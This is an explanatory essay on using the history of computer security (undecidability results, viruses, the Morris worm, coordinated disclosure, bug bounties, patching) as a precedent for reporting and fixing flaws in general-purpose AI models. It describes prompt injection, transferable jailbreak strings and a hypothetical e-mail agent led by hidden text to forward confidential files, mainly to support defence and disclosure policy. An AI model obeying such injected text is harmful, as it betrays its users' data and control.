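# General-purpose computing as a precedent for managing AI failures that cannot be listed in advance

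## In what sense were the failures of computers impossible to list in advance?

A general-purpose platform, such as a computer, an operating system or the internet, is a system whose uses other people choose after its makers release it. The makers of these platforms could not list in advance everything that would go wrong. Over several decades, people learned to manage the failures. Researchers reported errors to the makers, makers released fixes, programming language designers eliminated whole classes of error, and administrators restricted what programs could do and layered safeguards.

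General-purpose AI models raise a similar difficulty. These are trained models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, that can do many kinds of task without being built separately for each. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, sorts their risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, and describes these categories as "not exhaustive". Whether computing offers a precedent for AI depends first on what exactly nobody could list, because there are several possibilities.

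### Programmable machines and open networks

A machine is programmable if its owner can change what it does without rebuilding it. An adding machine's instructions are built into its hardware and fixed at the factory. A personal computer runs whatever instructions its owner loads. *The Generative Internet* (Zittrain, 2006) traces the personal computer's versatility to this separation of hardware from software.

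*On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) had given the idea a mathematical form before electronic computers existed. A Turing machine is an imaginary device with a finite table of rules and an endless tape of squares. At each step it reads one square, writes a symbol, moves left or right and changes its internal state according to the table. One such machine, the universal machine, can compute whatever any other Turing machine computes (De Mol, 2018, *Turing Machines*). It does so by reading a description of the other machine from its own tape. That description is a program, written in the same kind of symbols as any other data.

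An operating system, such as Windows or Linux, is the software between a computer's hardware and the programs that run on it. It provides common services, so a programmer can have a page printed without knowing how each printer expects its data. It also controls which users and programs may read, change or run each file. Zittrain (2008), in *The Generative Pattern*, calls operating systems "intentionally incomplete", since their makers built them to run code that strangers would write later.

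The internet carries data in packets, small blocks that bear a destination address. Its central rulebook, the Internet Protocol, covers how to address and move packets and contains almost nothing about what they are for. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) gave the reasoning behind such designs in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*. They argued that some functions work completely and correctly only with the help of the application at the two ends of a connection, so a network's own attempt to provide them is redundant or incomplete. They also pointed out that designers often specify a network before anyone knows its applications and are then tempted to "help". Their example is digitised speech. In a live conversation, a slightly damaged packet is better than a late one, because the listener can ask the speaker to repeat a sentence. In a recorded voice message, accuracy matters and delay hardly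 does. A network that delayed packets to make them perfect would therefore suit recorded messages but make live conversation worse.

Zittrain calls the resulting quality generativity, a system's "capacity to produce unanticipated change through unfiltered contributions from broad and varied audiences". He measures it by how much effort the system saves, how many tasks it suits, how easily people learn to adapt it, how easily they can get it, and how readily one person's adaptation passes to others. The Internet Governance Project's *Zittrain's Future of the Internet Reviewed* (2008) objects that generativity is an outcome of politics, economics and history, and that no designer can build it in. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (2010) keeps the concept but ties it to both the network's architecture and the presence of enough general-purpose machines at its edges on which users can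 install any application they like. On either view, the makers released the platform before most of its uses existed.

### The vocabulary of flaws

An imaginary picture viewer can illustrate most of the basic terms for software security failures. Suppose the viewer reserves memory based on the width and height stated in a picture file, then copies in the picture without checking that it fits. This is a *flaw*, a condition or behaviour of a system that lets someone or something violate a stated or implied policy about safety, security or another matter. It is also a *vulnerability*, because an attacker can use it to break the system's security. The attacker might build an *exploit*, in this case a picture file whose surplus data overwrites the neighbouring memory and makes the computer run the attacker's own instructions. The vulnerability is a *zero-day* as long as the people who could fix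 it do not know of it or have no fix yet. A *patch* is a change to the released viewer that removes the flaw, in this case a line or two of code that compares the sizes before copying.

Software can cause harm without a flaw of this kind. An operating system that lets its owner run anyone's program will, as Zittrain notes, also let the owner run a malicious one. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defines a virus as a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. In 1983 Cohen spent eight hours writing one for a shared Unix computer, hid it in a new graphics utility and announced the utility on the system's bulletin board. In each of five trials the virus gained him every right on the system in under an hour, and once in under five minutes. Cohen deliberately exploited no programming errors. The virus spread because users ran the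 utility with their own permissions, which included the right to change their own programs.

### Uses, inputs and ways of failing

Zittrain had in mind open-ended *uses*. Personal computers displaced dedicated word processors and took over some of the work of cash registers, and no manufacturer had to plan for either. A list of failures would have had to include those of all these later programs and every use a thief or vandal might find for the machine.

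*Inputs* can be too numerous to list even when the use is fixed. The picture viewer has one job, but anyone can send it any file. A function that adds two 64-bit numbers has an even simpler job, but it has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A tester who tried a billion pairs a second would need about 10²² years to try them all, even though everyone knows what the right answer is for each pair.

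*Ways of failing* can be missing from a list even when the use and inputs are ordinary. Saltzer and colleagues describe a network at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that joined several local networks through gateways, computers that pass packets on. Its designers expected data to be damaged in transmission, so they protected each hop from one gateway to the next with a checksum, a short number computed from the data that will almost certainly change if the data does. One gateway then developed a fault in its memory, where no checksum applied, and swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. Application programmers had assumed that the network was reliable. The fault damaged source files of an operating system, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old listings.

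"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a check that would have caught the swapped bytes even though no one had anticipated that fault. Suppose a file must be sent from computer A to computer B. The disk may return wrong data, the software may copy it incorrectly, the processor may make an error, the network may lose or repeat a packet, and either computer may crash. Engineers could add safeguards to every step. Alternatively, B can read the finished copy back from its own disk, compute a checksum and send it to A, which compares it with the original's checksum and starts again if they differ. This check doesn't depend on what caused the error. It works because success is exactly defined (the copy equals the original), the comparison happens before anyone relies on the copy, and the original is still available for another attempt.

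It can therefore be possible to limit the consequences of failures that nobody can list. Cohen made the same point about viruses. If an administrator divides users into groups between which no information can pass, a virus that starts in one group stays there, whatever it looks like and even if nobody notices it. But the groups can then no longer share information, which Cohen thought unacceptable to people who want to benefit from one another's work. He argued that finer controls, which track each piece of information exactly, require too much computation to be practical, and that cautious approximations keep blocking harmless exchanges until the system moves towards isolation anyway.

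### The undecidability results

Besides the number of cases, there is a logical obstacle. A yes-or-no problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers every instance correctly. Turing proved that no machine can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever print a given symbol. Textbooks usually present the result as the halting problem: no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the run will eventually stop.

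Henry Rice generalised this in 1953 by proving that every property of what programs compute is undecidable, apart from the trivial properties that all programs have or that none has. For example, whether a program ever outputs the customer's password is undecidable. Rice's theorem concerns behaviour, so a question about the program's text, such as whether it is longer than a hundred lines, is still easy to answer.

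Cohen applied the same kind of argument to viruses, and his version is short enough to follow in full.

1. Suppose someone has written a perfect detector, D. It accepts any program, always finishes, returns "virus" if the program infects other programs and returns "not a virus" if it does not.
2. Now write a program, CV, that contains a copy of D. When CV runs, it first applies D to CV's own text.
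3. If D returns "virus", CV stops without infecting anything. CV is then not a virus, and D was wrong.
4. If D returns "not a virus", CV infects another program. CV is then a virus, and D was wrong again.
5. D has no other answer to give. A perfect detector therefore cannot exist.

Journault, Lafourcade and colleagues, who turned Cohen's proof into a teaching activity, note that it closely resembles Turing's. Cohen's other arguments are closer to practice than this proof, which may look like a trick that depends on one contrived program. A virus can insert random, useless statements into each copy of itself, and he showed by a similar contradiction that no algorithm can always recognise two such versions as equivalent. Watching what programs do instead of reading their code does not help in general either. A compiler, which translates source code into a runnable program, can compile a new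 version of itself, which makes it a virus under Cohen's definition. Someone therefore has to define which uses of a system's services are legitimate before a detector can look for the others.

The proof excludes a detector that is right about every program. It does not exclude one that sometimes errs, and Cohen considered accepting many false alarms and some misses to stop a large number of viruses. Any particular virus can be detected. His sample virus marked infected files with the line 1234567, and a scanner could refuse to run any file that began with it, but an attacker who knew of the scanner could change the line to 123456. Cohen expected viruses and defences to coexist, each effective against some of the other.

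The same difficulty arises with the permission rules of an operating system. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) models them as a table with a row for each user or running program and a column for each file. Each cell lists the rights that the user or program has over the file. Commands test for certain rights and then change the table. In the paper's example, Sam creates two files, Code and Data, and lets Joe run Code and read Data. The safety question is whether some sequence of permitted commands could ever give a right to someone who should not have it. The paper proves that no algorithm can answer this question for arbitrary sets of commands. The proof, which Rothstein (2005) explains in the lecture slides *The Harrison-Rizzo-Ullman result*, makes the table imitate a Turing machine, so that an answer about rights would also be an answer about the machine.

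Harrison and colleagues noted that a designer may still be able to prove a particular protection system safe, just as people prove that the grammar of a particular programming language is unambiguous even though no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous. They gave an algorithm for deciding safety in systems where each command makes only one change, although they admitted that such systems "are not terribly realistic". In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found and repaired an error in the analysis of this simple class and another in the step from one version of the safety question to a second. O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Foundational Results* gives a better example. Also in 1976, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system whose security an algorithm can decide in time proportional to the system's size.

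Both kinds of result can hold because, although every checker fails on some program, different checkers can fail on different programs. Anyone can read a ten-line program that prints a greeting and prove that it stops. Programmers can also write larger programs in a restrained style that makes a proof possible, as the builders of a few formally verified operating-system kernels have done.

The theorems about Turing machines assume unlimited memory, as De Mol points out, but real computers have finite memory. A machine with finite memory must eventually stop or repeat an earlier state, so an observer could in principle determine whether it halts by watching it for long enough. This has little practical value, because even one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, roughly 10²⁴⁶⁶.

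### A specified core and a trained model

A proof about a program needs an exact statement of what the program must do. Such statements exist for the lowest layers of a computer. The instruction set, the list of a processor's elementary operations, specifies what each operation does to the machine's memory, and the permission rules specify who may read, change or run a file. A manufacturer cannot list everything its processor will be used for, or know whether it will run a spreadsheet or a virus, but it does know what the addition instruction must return, and a chip that returns anything else is defective.

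A large language model takes a stretch of text, divided into tokens (words or parts of words), and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities come from a long chain of arithmetic on the model's weights, or parameters, which often number in the billions. Developers set the weights through *training* rather than by hand. A program has the model predict tokens in a very large body of text, and after each batch it shifts the weights slightly to make the actual next tokens more probable. Further training favours answers that people prefer or that score well on automatic checks. Some developers publish the result as an *open-weight model*, so that anyone can run and alter a copy.

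The *prompt* is the text that the model receives when someone uses it: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and any accompanying documents. An *AI agent* is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to take actions over many steps.

The arithmetic inside a language model is as well specified as any other program, but nobody has a complete statement of which output is right for which prompt. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ different prompts of a thousand tokens, far too many to test. Addition also has too many inputs to test, but an engineer can prove an adding circuit correct because one rule gives the right sum for every pair of numbers. No comparable rule gives the right reply to a letter from a distressed customer, and the developer's written policies and training examples only partly specify what that reply should be.

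The missing specification is a more basic obstacle to proof than undecidability. A language model produces one token by a finite calculation that always ends, so Turing's and Rice's theorems do not rule out a proof about that calculation. The theorems apply again when an agent can write and run its own programs.

Cohen remarked that there is no fundamental distinction between information that serves as data and information that serves as program. Designers of ordinary software can still impose one. For example, a picture viewer without errors treats every file as a picture and never as instructions. Fritz (2025), in *Fundamental Risks in the Current Deployment of General-Purpose AI Models*, argues that current language models lack such a separation and that it is unclear how to impose it. Instructions and documents reach the model as a single sequence of tokens. This makes *prompt injection*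 possible, where someone places text in a web page or e-mail and the model treats it as an instruction. In a *jailbreak*, a related attack, the user writes an input that gets the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. This worries Fritz more because applications now give models an almost "operating system"-like role. *The Cybersecurity Crisis of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) had already traced such weaknesses to the basic properties of these models and to their use of natural language for instructions. Neither work proves that a separation is impossible.

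Proof is also sometimes possible for trained models. Fritz points to robustness certification and to differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what an observer can learn about any one person from the output of a computation. Researchers have proved guarantees of both kinds for AI methods, in each case after someone had stated the desired property exactly. Fritz prefers such guarantees to tests wherever they are available.

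The contrast with computers is less sharp than it may seem, because much ordinary software also lacks a complete specification. Nobody has written down everything a word processor should do, which is why the definition of a flaw has to include policies that the makers only implied. Even a specified core can permit what its owners fear. In 1984 Cohen demonstrated a virus on a system built on the Bell-LaPadula model, a set of rules that keep secrets from flowing down to people without clearance. The virus spread from a lower security level to a higher one without breaking any rule, because the rules concerned secrecy and allowed information to move in that direction.

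An AI agent runs on an ordinary computer, so its operator can still use the older kind of rule, such as denying it permission to change the payroll database. The operating system can enforce that rule without determining why the model tried to make a change. No such rule can determine whether the agent has made good changes to the files it is allowed to edit, and people may disagree about whether a bad change is a flaw in the model.

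## Can flaws in AI models be disclosed as software flaws are?

Nobody can list a general-purpose platform's failures in advance, so its makers have to learn of many from the people who run into them. Software vendors at first had no settled way to receive such reports, and researchers who found vulnerabilities disagreed about whom to tell. Most eventually accepted coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishes it after a fix or a deadline. AI developers have begun to copy this procedure, but their models differ from ordinary software in ways that affect nearly every step.

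### From the Morris worm to coordinated disclosure

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone's help. According to Communications of the ACM, it exploited two errors in the configuration of Unix systems, guessable passwords and a buffer overflow. The buffer overflow was the same kind of error as the unchecked copying in the imaginary picture viewer. Claims Journal (2015) reports that the worm hit about 6,000 computers. The internet then connected about 60,000, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The network became so slow that a warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), three miles away.

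Programmers at MIT, Berkeley and Utah each worked out part of how the worm operated, but nobody had the job of combining their findings and distributing repairs. Two computer scientists at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, did that job for 72 hours and then recommended a permanent team. Within weeks DARPA set up the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University, whose coordination centre became known as CERT/CC. In its announcement, DARPA (1988) reasoned that no single organisation could keep enough expertise for so many different networks and systems. The team would therefore help people find and repair vulnerabilities as well as respond to emergencies. It later built secure channels to about 800 software developers.

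A researcher who reported a vulnerability to CERT/CC or to a vendor still could not make the vendor fix it. Some researchers turned to *full disclosure*, publishing everything they knew at once, often with a working exploit, on mailing lists such as Bugtraq. Culp (2001), who ran Microsoft's security response centre, attacked this practice in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, after a year in which worms such as Code Red and Nimda had caused billions of dollars of damage. He claimed that every one of these worms had exploited vulnerabilities for which someone had published step-by-step instructions (passage reproduced by the University of Fribourg).

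Defenders of full disclosure doubted that vendors would act without it. The cryptographer Schneier (2001) answered Culp publicly. He also pointed out, in an article by the journalist Buckley, that a vendor can deny a vague report. Levy (2001), who moderated Bugtraq and called full disclosure "a necessary evil", had already objected to plans for sharing details only within closed groups. He could not see how such groups would deal with open-source software, because an update to it reveals the vulnerability it repairs.

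Much of the software industry settled on disclosure deadlines. In 2000 CERT/CC adopted a policy of publishing vulnerabilities after 45 days whether or not the vendor had a patch. Project Zero, a Google team that has looked for zero-days in widely used software since 2014, normally gives vendors 90 days. A deadline lets a vendor prepare a patch before most attackers learn of the vulnerability, and prevents the vendor from keeping it secret indefinitely.

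In 1999 MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, started a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Each vulnerability gets one identifier, so a researcher, a vendor and an administrator can be sure they are discussing the same one. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report AI flaws, explains that authorised organisations issue identifiers within their own areas and MITRE handles disputes.

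Vendors also began to pay for bug reports. Netscape offered rewards for bugs in its web browser in 1995, and companies such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd now run these *bug bounty* programmes for other firms. A plain vulnerability disclosure programme gives researchers a way to report flaws and often public credit, but no money. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) reviews earlier research which found that bounties increase the number of reports, often at a lower cost than internal security work.

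A researcher who tests someone else's system may break a law against unauthorised access or a US copyright rule against circumventing technical locks. The US Copyright Office has granted limited exemptions for security research, and in 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring computer-crime charges over good-faith research. A vendor can also offer a *safe harbour*, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its published rules, but the promise binds only that vendor.

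### One report from discovery to publication

The picture viewer can show how these arrangements fit together.

1. A researcher feeds the viewer thousands of deliberately damaged picture files. One of them crashes it, and she traces the crash to the unchecked copying.
2. She looks up the maker's reporting address and reads its policy to see what she may test. She then sends the file, an explanation and the viewer's version number. A 90-day deadline starts.
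3. The maker's security team opens the file in the same version and sees the same crash. The team estimates how much damage an attacker could do and obtains a CVE identifier.
4. A programmer traces the error to a library, a piece of ready-made code, that a dozen other companies also use to read pictures. CERT/CC contacts those companies so that all of them can release patches on the same day.
5. The programmer adds the missing comparison. The maker releases the patch with a notice that gives the CVE identifier and the affected versions, and administrators search their computers for those versions.
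6. The researcher publishes the details and collects her bounty. If the maker had ignored her, she would have published at the deadline, and users could at least have stopped opening strangers' pictures.

The procedure works smoothly here because the same file crashes the same version every time, administrators can tell from the version number whether they are affected, and a line or two of code removes the flaw.

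### Does disclosure speed up patches?

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, tested the claim that publicity makes vendors patch faster. Using records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq, they estimated that disclosure made vendors 137 per cent more likely to patch and that instant disclosure brought patches forward by almost 29 days. Vendors patched severe vulnerabilities faster than mild ones, and open-source vendors were faster than others.

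Vendors also responded more slowly to vulnerabilities that CERT/CC had not handled. Arora and colleagues suggest that CERT/CC may have had better contacts at the vendors and that vendors may have valued its analysis. This result supports using a trusted coordinator as well as publicity.

Publicly disclosed vulnerabilities differ systematically from those kept private, so the estimated effect of disclosure on patching speed depends on how researchers adjust for the differences. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) informally re-analyses data from 2001 to 2003 released by Arora and colleagues. In the raw data, publicly disclosed vulnerabilities stayed unpatched longer, which the blog attributes to people tending to report the most dangerous ones privately and vendors dealing with those first. After a rough adjustment, the blog concludes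 that patches took about 35 per cent longer for private reports than for public ones, with a gap of about 90 per cent for low-severity vulnerabilities and 13 per cent for high-severity ones.

This evidence is weak because the model fits the data poorly and the blog's description of it seems inconsistent. The blog reports a positive coefficient for private disclosure, which in this type of model would normally mean *earlier* patches.

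Kenna Security, a security company, and the Cyentia Institute analysed 473 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited. They concluded that releasing exploit code before a patch did not make companies fix the problem more urgently, according to a press release carried by TMCnet (2020). The release promotes Kenna's own research, and releasing exploit code differs from announcing that a vulnerability exists. The two findings are still compatible, because the threat of publication can hurry a vendor even if an early working exploit adds no further pressure.

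### Reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of "products with digital elements" (hardware and software that connect to a device or network) to report any vulnerability that they know attackers are exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of it and a full notification within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting. A final report is due within 14 days of a corrective measure becoming available. Manufacturers must also report severe security incidents by the same first two deadlines, with a final report due within a month.

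Manufacturers file these reports on a single website. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, opened it on the day the reporting duty began. A national incident response team receives each report and forwards it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available (Help Net Security, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, 2026). The team may delay forwarding a report in exceptional circumstances. The manufacturer must also tell affected users (Mondaq, *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*).

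The duty is narrower than coordinated disclosure. According to Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report*, a zero-day triggers the duty only if there is evidence that someone has exploited it maliciously. The researcher who found the picture viewer's error before any attacker did would therefore still depend on the maker's goodwill and her own deadline.

Many AI services may fall outside the duty. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* explains that software used only through a browser is not itself a covered product, but that remote processing is covered when a covered product needs it for one of its functions. On that reading, the Act does not cover a chatbot on a website, but it may cover the developer's servers behind an assistant that people install on their phones. The Act also defines severe incidents by their effect on data and important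 functions and by whether they involve running malicious code, so a model that gives its user dangerous medical advice would not obviously cause one.

### What counts as a flaw in a model?

The viewer's maker could confirm the report by opening a file. When a report concerns a language model, people may disagree about whether anything went wrong. Under the broad definition of a flaw, which Longpre, Zhu and colleagues also use, that depends on an explicit or implicit policy. This definition helps when the developer has published a rule that the model broke, but if the policy is only implicit, someone has to decide what it was. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that this involves value judgements about acceptable behaviour, which others may dispute.

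Suppose a model advises a user to stop taking a prescribed medicine. The developer may have no rule about that medicine, and the advice might be right for one patient and dangerous for another. The model also picks each token partly by chance, so the same prompt may produce a sensible answer the next time. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, therefore recommend that a report on a model's outputs state how often the relevant prompts produce bad ones. If the dangerous advice appeared in 3 of 200 attempts, the developer could measure the rate again after changing the model, though someone would still have to decide what rate was acceptable.

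The organisers of a 2024 exercise at DEF CON, an annual hacker conference, tried to settle such questions in advance. They gave participants documents that stated each model's purpose and the scope of the test, and asked for reports with statistically valid evidence. The documents were in effect a partial specification, and an independent panel ruled on disputes that they did not settle. Longpre and colleagues take the exercise as a sign that such testing is feasible on a large scale.

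Another approach is to judge a failure only by its effects. Piao and colleagues describe the view that a command which leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability, whether it exploits a database or a language model. The existing rules about who may read or change the data then serve as the specification. This suits AI agents that handle files and e-mail, but it leaves out the medical advice, which broke no such rule.

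### One flaw in many models

When several vendors share a software vulnerability through a common library, as the makers of picture viewers did, each vendor can check whether its product contains the library. Two AI models can share a flaw even if they have different developers and weights. Longpre and Appel call such flaws "transferable", and report that a flaw in one general-purpose system is often present in similar ones. In 2023, for example, Zou and colleagues used an automatic search on open-weight models to find strings of characters that worked as jailbreaks. Many of these strings also worked on commercial chatbots.

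AI systems probably share flaws largely because developers train their models by similar methods on overlapping text, and because many products run on the same few models. No list of components shows which systems share a flaw, so someone has to try the input that triggers it on each one. The result may soon be out of date, because a company can change a model on its own servers without showing users a new version number. The researcher may then be unable to reproduce the flaw.

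An early attempt to notify many vendors of a flaw drew little response. Boucher and colleagues found that a single change to a text's encoding, invisible to a human reader, could disrupt several companies' commercial language systems. They reported it, but most of the companies did not introduce fixes at the time, according to Piao and colleagues.

A transferable flaw also makes it harder to decide when to publish. If the researcher publishes after one developer fixes its model, attackers can try the same input on every model whose developer does not yet know about the flaw. The makers of the picture viewers could agree on a common date because CERT/CC knew whom to contact.

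### Standard reports and a shared coordinator

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes rebuilding these arrangements for AI. The position paper has 34 authors from software security, machine learning, law, social science and policy. They want researchers to follow agreed rules and submit a standard report. In Longpre and Appel's more detailed description, the report identifies the system, when and how the flaw appeared, how to reproduce it and which policy it violates. It also includes labels that help the developer decide what to handle first.

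They also ask each developer to run a disclosure programme that takes reports on safety and trustworthiness as well as security. Researchers could report anonymously. A safe harbour would protect them from the developer's terms of service, which may deter ordinary research by forbidding "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection. The developer would promise not to take legal action without evidence that a researcher had broken the programme's rules. Johnson, of the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, notes that the paper also urges governments buying AI to favour systems open to outside evaluation.

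For transferable flaws, the authors propose a Disclosure Coordination Center with a role much like CERT/CC's. It would pass each report to every developer, data supplier, model host, app maker and government agency that needed it, and eventually to the public. For sensitive flaws, it would also set the publication deadline and consider requests to extend it.

The authors argue for all this largely by analogy with software security, where outsiders have long reported flaws. Some of them work for HackerOne, Bugcrowd, Google and Microsoft, so they know the existing system well and their employers have an interest in its future.

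In a 2026 study, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Only three of the systems let reporters stay anonymous, while nine allow public disclosure and eight coordinate with other organisations. The forms have between 7 and 53 fields. Most identify the model only by name, although developers said they also need its version and how the user accessed it. Many AI researchers did not know the channels existed. The study found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

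The team also built a reporting system, FLARE-AI. Reporters first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the system directs them to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report, since even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise, their answers determine which further questions appear. Six fields are compulsory, and the longest version of the form has about 30.

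FLARE-AI then produces a report in a standard, machine-readable format. The reporter can keep it or send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases in one step. FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally by default, which reduces the risk that attackers will steal a collection of reports on unfixed flaws.

A researcher with a jailbreak that works on five companies' models could therefore fill in one form instead of five. The companies would still have to agree on a date for publication. Security researchers tried early prototypes on flaws they had already found. They pointed out unclear terms and missing options, which the team corrected. Nobody has yet shown that FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes, and the team leaves that question to future research.

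### What AI developers accept

Piao and colleagues examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products and found that 36 per cent had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 48 companies (18 per cent) explicitly mentioned AI vulnerabilities. The shares below describe only the policies that address AI vulnerabilities.

| Subject of the report | Share that accepts it, in Piao and colleagues' study |
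|---|---|
| Breach of a traditional security goal, such as unauthorised access to data | 91% |
| Copying a model by means of its answers | 90% |
| Inputs altered slightly to make a model err | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 27% |
| Hallucination, a false statement that the model presents as fact | 17% |

The companies mostly accept reports of failures that they can describe in older security terms. They are least willing to accept reports that depend on a judgement about what the model should have written. Yet Piao and colleagues found that most of the 320 public incidents they examined involving AI companies in their sample concerned content safety. A developer that rejects a bounty report about content may still handle the problem elsewhere.

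The large developers divide their channels in this way. When Longpre and colleagues prepared their 2026 study, Google's programme accepted three of its four categories of prompt attack and sent content violations to a separate channel. OpenAI's bounty programme on Bugcrowd concentrated on security flaws, and the company had another form for objectionable content. Anthropic ran an invitation-only bounty for model safety. An outsider who found a new jailbreak might have to work out which of a company's channels accepted it and whether any of them would pay.

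### Should researchers report every prompt injection privately?

*There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, a post on the security blog mbgsec, rejects private reporting of prompt injections, one of the most common AI weaknesses. According to the post, a developer can block one successful prompt, but someone will soon find another, often on the same day, because the model still cannot reliably tell instructions from other text. If the developer calls the vulnerability "fixed" anyway, users will believe they are safer than they are. It also argues that private reporting hides examples that would have helped users decide how much power to give an agent.

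The blog compares prompt injection to malware, another risk that comes with the technology itself. Security companies publicly share each new virus's *hash*, a short fingerprint of the file, as soon as they can, rather than reporting the virus privately to Microsoft or Apple. Blocking a single prompt is not a patch, just as blocking a single virus is not. Prompts are even less suited than malware to being listed this way, because a hash identifies one exact file and an attacker can reword a prompt as easily as a virus writer could change the marker in Cohen's example. Published prompts are useful mainly for showing what an attacker can make an agent do.

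Private reports can still reveal a pattern. Suppose twenty researchers each show an e-mail assistant forwarding confidential files because of text hidden in a message. Blocking those twenty pieces of text would achieve little, but together the reports show that the assistant should not be able to read strangers' messages and send files without asking its user. Longpre and colleagues want FLARE-AI to pass reports to shared databases partly so that other developers can recognise similar risks in their own systems. The blog also favours disclosure about an agent's architecture, since developers can make risky design choices without realising it. Its objection is therefore strongest against a developer that collects prompts in private and announces a fix for each, and much weaker against one that tells users what it blocked and what an attacker can still do.

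Before today's chatbots and agents existed, Lohn and Hoffman (2022) argued in *Securing AI* that users should be told about flaws in machine-learning models. The paper was written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. Software flaws are disclosed to the vendor first, they argue, because the vendor can usually supply a patch. Fixes for machine-learning models are often partial or costly, so the people who use a model have to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. The owner of a phone with a weak face-recognition lock, for instance, can turn the feature off or keep her most sensitive data elsewhere, but only if someone has told her about the weakness.

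Existing rules can work against disclosure. Lohn and Hoffman point to the British government's policy of not disclosing vulnerabilities in software that is "vulnerable-by-design", on the grounds that fixing one vulnerability in such software brings no security benefit. If officials applied the same reasoning to AI models, they could withhold flaws in the systems whose users most need a warning.

A warning to users also reaches attackers. Lohn and Hoffman thought this was less dangerous for machine learning than for ordinary software because the exploits of the time were unreliable outside the laboratory, and they recommended that researchers publish more of them. Many of their examples came from image recognition, where a pattern painted on a missile launcher might stop hiding it as soon as the light changed. Their reasoning does not apply to a jailbreak in plain English, which anyone can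 copy from social media and try on several chatbots. A notice about a jailbreak can leave out the prompt and describe what an attacker could achieve and which permissions to remove.

How much a user can do with such a notice depends on the product. A company that runs its own e-mail agent can stop it from sending attachments. Someone who talks to a chatbot on a website can often do little except stop using it for certain tasks. The Cyber Resilience Act's duty to inform affected users would help in some of these cases, but it applies only to products the law covers, and only after an attacker has exploited the vulnerability or a severe incident has occurred.

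## Why does patching work for software, and can a trained model be patched?

Reporting a flaw helps only if someone can fix it. Software vendors usually fix flaws with patches. Whether AI developers can do the same depends on what they can change in a trained model and how much each change affects the model's behavior beyond the reported case.

### From a crash to an installed patch

After the maker of the imaginary picture viewer reproduces the researcher's crash, a programmer looks for the cause. She runs the viewer under a debugger, a tool that can halt a program at any instruction, and finds the line that wrote outside the reserved memory. No earlier line compares the size of the picture with the size of that memory, so she adds the comparison. The viewer now shows an error message instead of copying a picture that is too large.

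Then she tests the new version. The researcher's file must no longer crash it, and a few thousand ordinary pictures must open exactly as they did before, because a careless patch can break something that worked. If the tests go well, the maker digitally signs the new version, so that customers' computers can confirm where it came from, and puts it on an update server. Each computer that checks the server downloads the new version, replaces the old one and restarts the viewer.

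The programmer saw one bad file, but the comparison she added applies to every picture anyone opens, including those made for attacks nobody has thought of yet. It leaves the rest of the viewer unchanged. Lohn and Hoffman write that security professionals have come to expect this kind of repair, a "relatively simple and localized change" to the code.

Some repairs are harder. A programmer may block one route to an error and overlook another. Lohn and Hoffman give the example of Spectre and Meltdown, two hardware vulnerabilities whose fixes took a long time to arrive and made computers slower.

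### The window of exposure

A flaw's window of exposure is the time during which an attacker could use it against some machine. The window opens when the maker releases the flawed version. It closes for each machine when the owner installs the patch, so it closes fully only when the last machine is patched.

*Is finding security holes a good idea?* (Rescorla, 2004) divides this period into stages. Someone discovers the flaw some time after the software is released. If the discoverer is malicious, a small group may exploit it privately. Once the flaw is publicly disclosed, many more attackers can begin to exploit it. The vendor often releases a fix on the day of disclosure.

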